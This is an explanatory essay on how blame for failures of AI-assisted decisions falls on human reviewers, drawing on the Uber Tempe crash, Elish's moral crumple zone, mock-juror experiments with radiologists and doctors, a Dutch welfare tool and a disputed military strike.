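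Professionals can be blamed for a system's failure, but following its recommendation can also protect them from blame. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although investigators found that both had contributed to the crash. In experiments, mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had rejected a correct AI warning, and people judged a doctor's treatment more reasonable if an AI had recommended it.

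### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on someone who had little control over it. That person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on this mistake, although the official investigation also found problems with training and with the feedback the aircraft gave its crew. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those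 rules, if the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer, and many of the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish notes that investigators had months to find the software fault before the public heard about it, and that the operators could hardly have known the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, widely reported accident in which they had some sign of trouble.

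Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they show that what she describes can happen, but not how often.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

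| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
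| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes control | Turns the wheel |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The driver got no alert during that second. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

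Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 miles per hour, and it was about 22 metres away when the software predicted the collision. Immediate full braking might have stopped the car in time, and would otherwise have made the impact much slower. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg 17 times, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

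Vasquez's phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had recordings that could reveal distracted operators but rarely checked them. It had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

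### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB does not assign blame, but others began to do so well before it adopted its report in November 2019. Within about a week of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. In March 2019, Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons in her letter. She had reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company.

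Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put a single person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

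Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. The stronger evidence for Elish's argument is that Uber's managers also made choices that increased the danger, and nobody prosecuted them. Prosecutors may find it easier to build a case on a video of one driver looking down than on a series of decisions by engineers and managers.

Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* discusses whether anyone in the driver's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. A driver who watched the road may have had several seconds to respond, depending on how well she could see Herzberg in the dark, but one who waited for the alert had no chance. Polk doubted that the video accurately showed how visible Herzberg was and asked for an expert analysis.

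Vasquez was supervising a moving machine. She had no recommendation to accept or reject and only seconds to act, while a loan officer can spend ten minutes on a file. Her case therefore provides no evidence about how often reviewers catch bad recommendations. But organisations that use AI advice can also remove other protections and rely on one person instead. Zillow's managers similarly left pricing experts responsible for individual valuations but gave them no power to stop the buying.

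### How responsible reviewers feel and how others judge them

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never blocked the right action, but in the last round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

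People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other groups. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so the people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

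The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, as expected, because the AI had removed every wrong action. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. A company could therefore make its reviewers feel responsible by leaving them a second option, even if that option did not improve safety. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because this could not save the drone.

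The drone experiment measured how people judged themselves. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 young adults to judge a fictional reviewer whose sentencing recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating facts. In one version, the AI only searched documents. In another, it made a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors and confirmed the result.

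Observers' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI did more, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Observers can therefore take a reviewer's limited control into account, at least when they read a short, clear description of it. After a real accident, however, people may see a video of the driver long before they learn how the software worked.

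The versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. It also covered only the reviewer and the AI. An AI cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, and blaming it may leave the court that bought the system and the company that built it without consequences.

### Radiologists who reject a correct warning

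Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed signs of lung cancer. Some read nothing about AI. Others learned either that an AI had found the abnormality or that it had missed it too, and some of them also learned how often the AI was wrong.

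The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 64% to 65% |
| The AI had also missed it | 50.0% | 64% to 65% |
| The AI had also missed it, and its error rate for all-clear results | 34.0% | 56.4% |

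The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when it had missed it. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist no significant protection compared with having no AI, unless participants also learned its error rate. They may have concluded that a case must be hard if a system that is rarely wrong had missed it too. Error rates also softened their judgement when the AI had been right, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

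Lawsuits give a one-sided picture of a reviewer's judgement. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a real bleed. A radiologist who rejects the 90 false alarms and one of the real bleeds has done well overall, but a jury will hear only about the missed bleed. A radiologist who worries about being sued may accept more false alarms, and patients may then have unnecessary tests. The study's percentages do not predict verdicts, because its participants read short summaries and did not discuss the case as a real jury would.

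A follow-up experiment shows that how a radiologist works with an AI can affect blame even if the patient's outcome is the same. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after.

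A second reading may improve care, but the heart-sound experiment described earlier found no benefit from having physicians judge first. A hospital could therefore adopt this order mainly to look careful in court.

### When following the AI protects a professional

Legal scholars once worried that malpractice law would stop doctors from following AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard treatment and an AI might recommend something else. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this concern with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries are drawn from the public.

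Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, to show how much the AI's recommendation changed ratings of the same treatment.

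| Who judged | Standard dose: AI for / against | Other dose: AI for / against |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

In all six comparisons, the doctor's choice seemed more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was among the physicians, who rated the decision to give a non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it.

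The protection was modest. All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so even a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice did not seem clearly unreasonable. Doctors who followed advice to depart from standard treatment got about the same ratings as doctors who rejected such advice. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions may have changed since. But the American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which used a similar case in March 2020.

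When a doctor can choose either way, these incentives mostly favour agreeing with the AI. Rejecting a warning that turns out to be correct can make a doctor look negligent, and an AI's support can make a harmful choice look reasonable. A similar wish to share the blame may explain why Kentucky's judges followed a recommendation that told them nothing new. Yet a doctor who follows an AI's wrong advice may still take most of the blame.

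### When only disagreement needs a reason

Employers can make it easier for reviewers to agree with a recommendation, even without the threat of a lawsuit. A Dutch municipality uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that developers write to match the law, and legal experts check those rules. Its logic should therefore be easier to trace than a machine-learning model's, though the city's public algorithm register contains little information about how it works.

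de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined the tool with eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. The register emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision. But caseworkers who depart from Avola's recommendation have to write a justification, and quality-assurance staff check it. One participant, a legal adviser from outside the municipality, suggested that this and a lack of time might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing.

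The arrangement makes agreement less work. A caseworker has to write ten justifications to correct ten wrong recommendations, but none to accept them. Checking only the overrides can reveal which ones were unjustified, but not which errors caseworkers missed. The municipality could correct this imbalance by also checking a random sample of accepted recommendations.

Nobody has shown that Avola's caseworkers give in to this pressure. The study included no caseworkers and did not measure their decisions. To find weaknesses in the system, the researchers developed a hypothetical scenario in which a caseworker accepts a recommendation based on outdated data and a person is wrongly denied benefits. Allegheny County's supervisors had a similar duty and still often rejected the "mandatory" label.

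The researchers found that the municipality could not say how often Avola was wrong. In its own assessment of the tool, the municipality described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. When someone complains, the municipality passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. That caseworker may then have to find an error they already missed, and if other caseworkers are missing the same error, it might go unnoticed.

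### A disputed strike in Minab

Military targeting also depends on the claim that a person makes the final decision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

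Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The software reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

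A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent on each target. To judge whether human review was a real safeguard, investigators would need to find out what the person who approved the strike could see, how much time they had and whether the warnings reached them. Until then, the reports are not enough to blame either the software or that person.

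### Moving responsibility back to companies

Developers and the organisations that use their systems often have more power to prevent errors than the reviewer does. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention during drives. It also let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software, and changed that software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. The NTSB recommended that regulators require companies to submit safety plans, including measures against operator inattention, before testing such cars on public roads. Punishing Vasquez may have warned other operators to watch the road, but no operator could have made these changes.

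Liability can give companies a financial reason to prevent errors before they cause harm. Suppose a developer could spend €200,000 on a repair that prevents 50 errors, each of which would cause €10,000 of harm. The repair is worth making because it would avoid €500,000 of harm. But if reviewers and their employers pay for all the harm, the developer has no financial reason to make the repair unless customers demand it or refuse to buy the system.

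Professionals disagree about how to share liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, reported that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. An injured patient can also easily identify the doctor who signed the report, but may struggle to prove a fault in a model that nobody can fully explain.

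Others argue that professionals must remain answerable for their own decisions. A doctor can examine the patient and notice facts that the developer could not have known. If the developer paid for every error, the doctor would have less reason to look for such facts. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and correct it. If responsibility is shared widely, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may each blame the others.

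These arguments justify holding reviewers responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed and done, but not for a hidden fault or a workload that left no time to check. The European Union's oversight rules lend some support to this view by requiring organisations to give reviewers training, authority and support. However, they do not specify who is liable when a reviewer misses an error.

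A court could use tests with planted errors to decide whether a reviewer acted reasonably. A radiologist who misses an error has a weak excuse if 95 out of 100 radiologists notice a similar one under the same working conditions, but if only 40 notice it, the fault lies mainly in how the review was set up. A hospital whose own test had shown the lower figure would find it harder to blame its radiologist, because it would have known that most of its reviewers could not catch the error.
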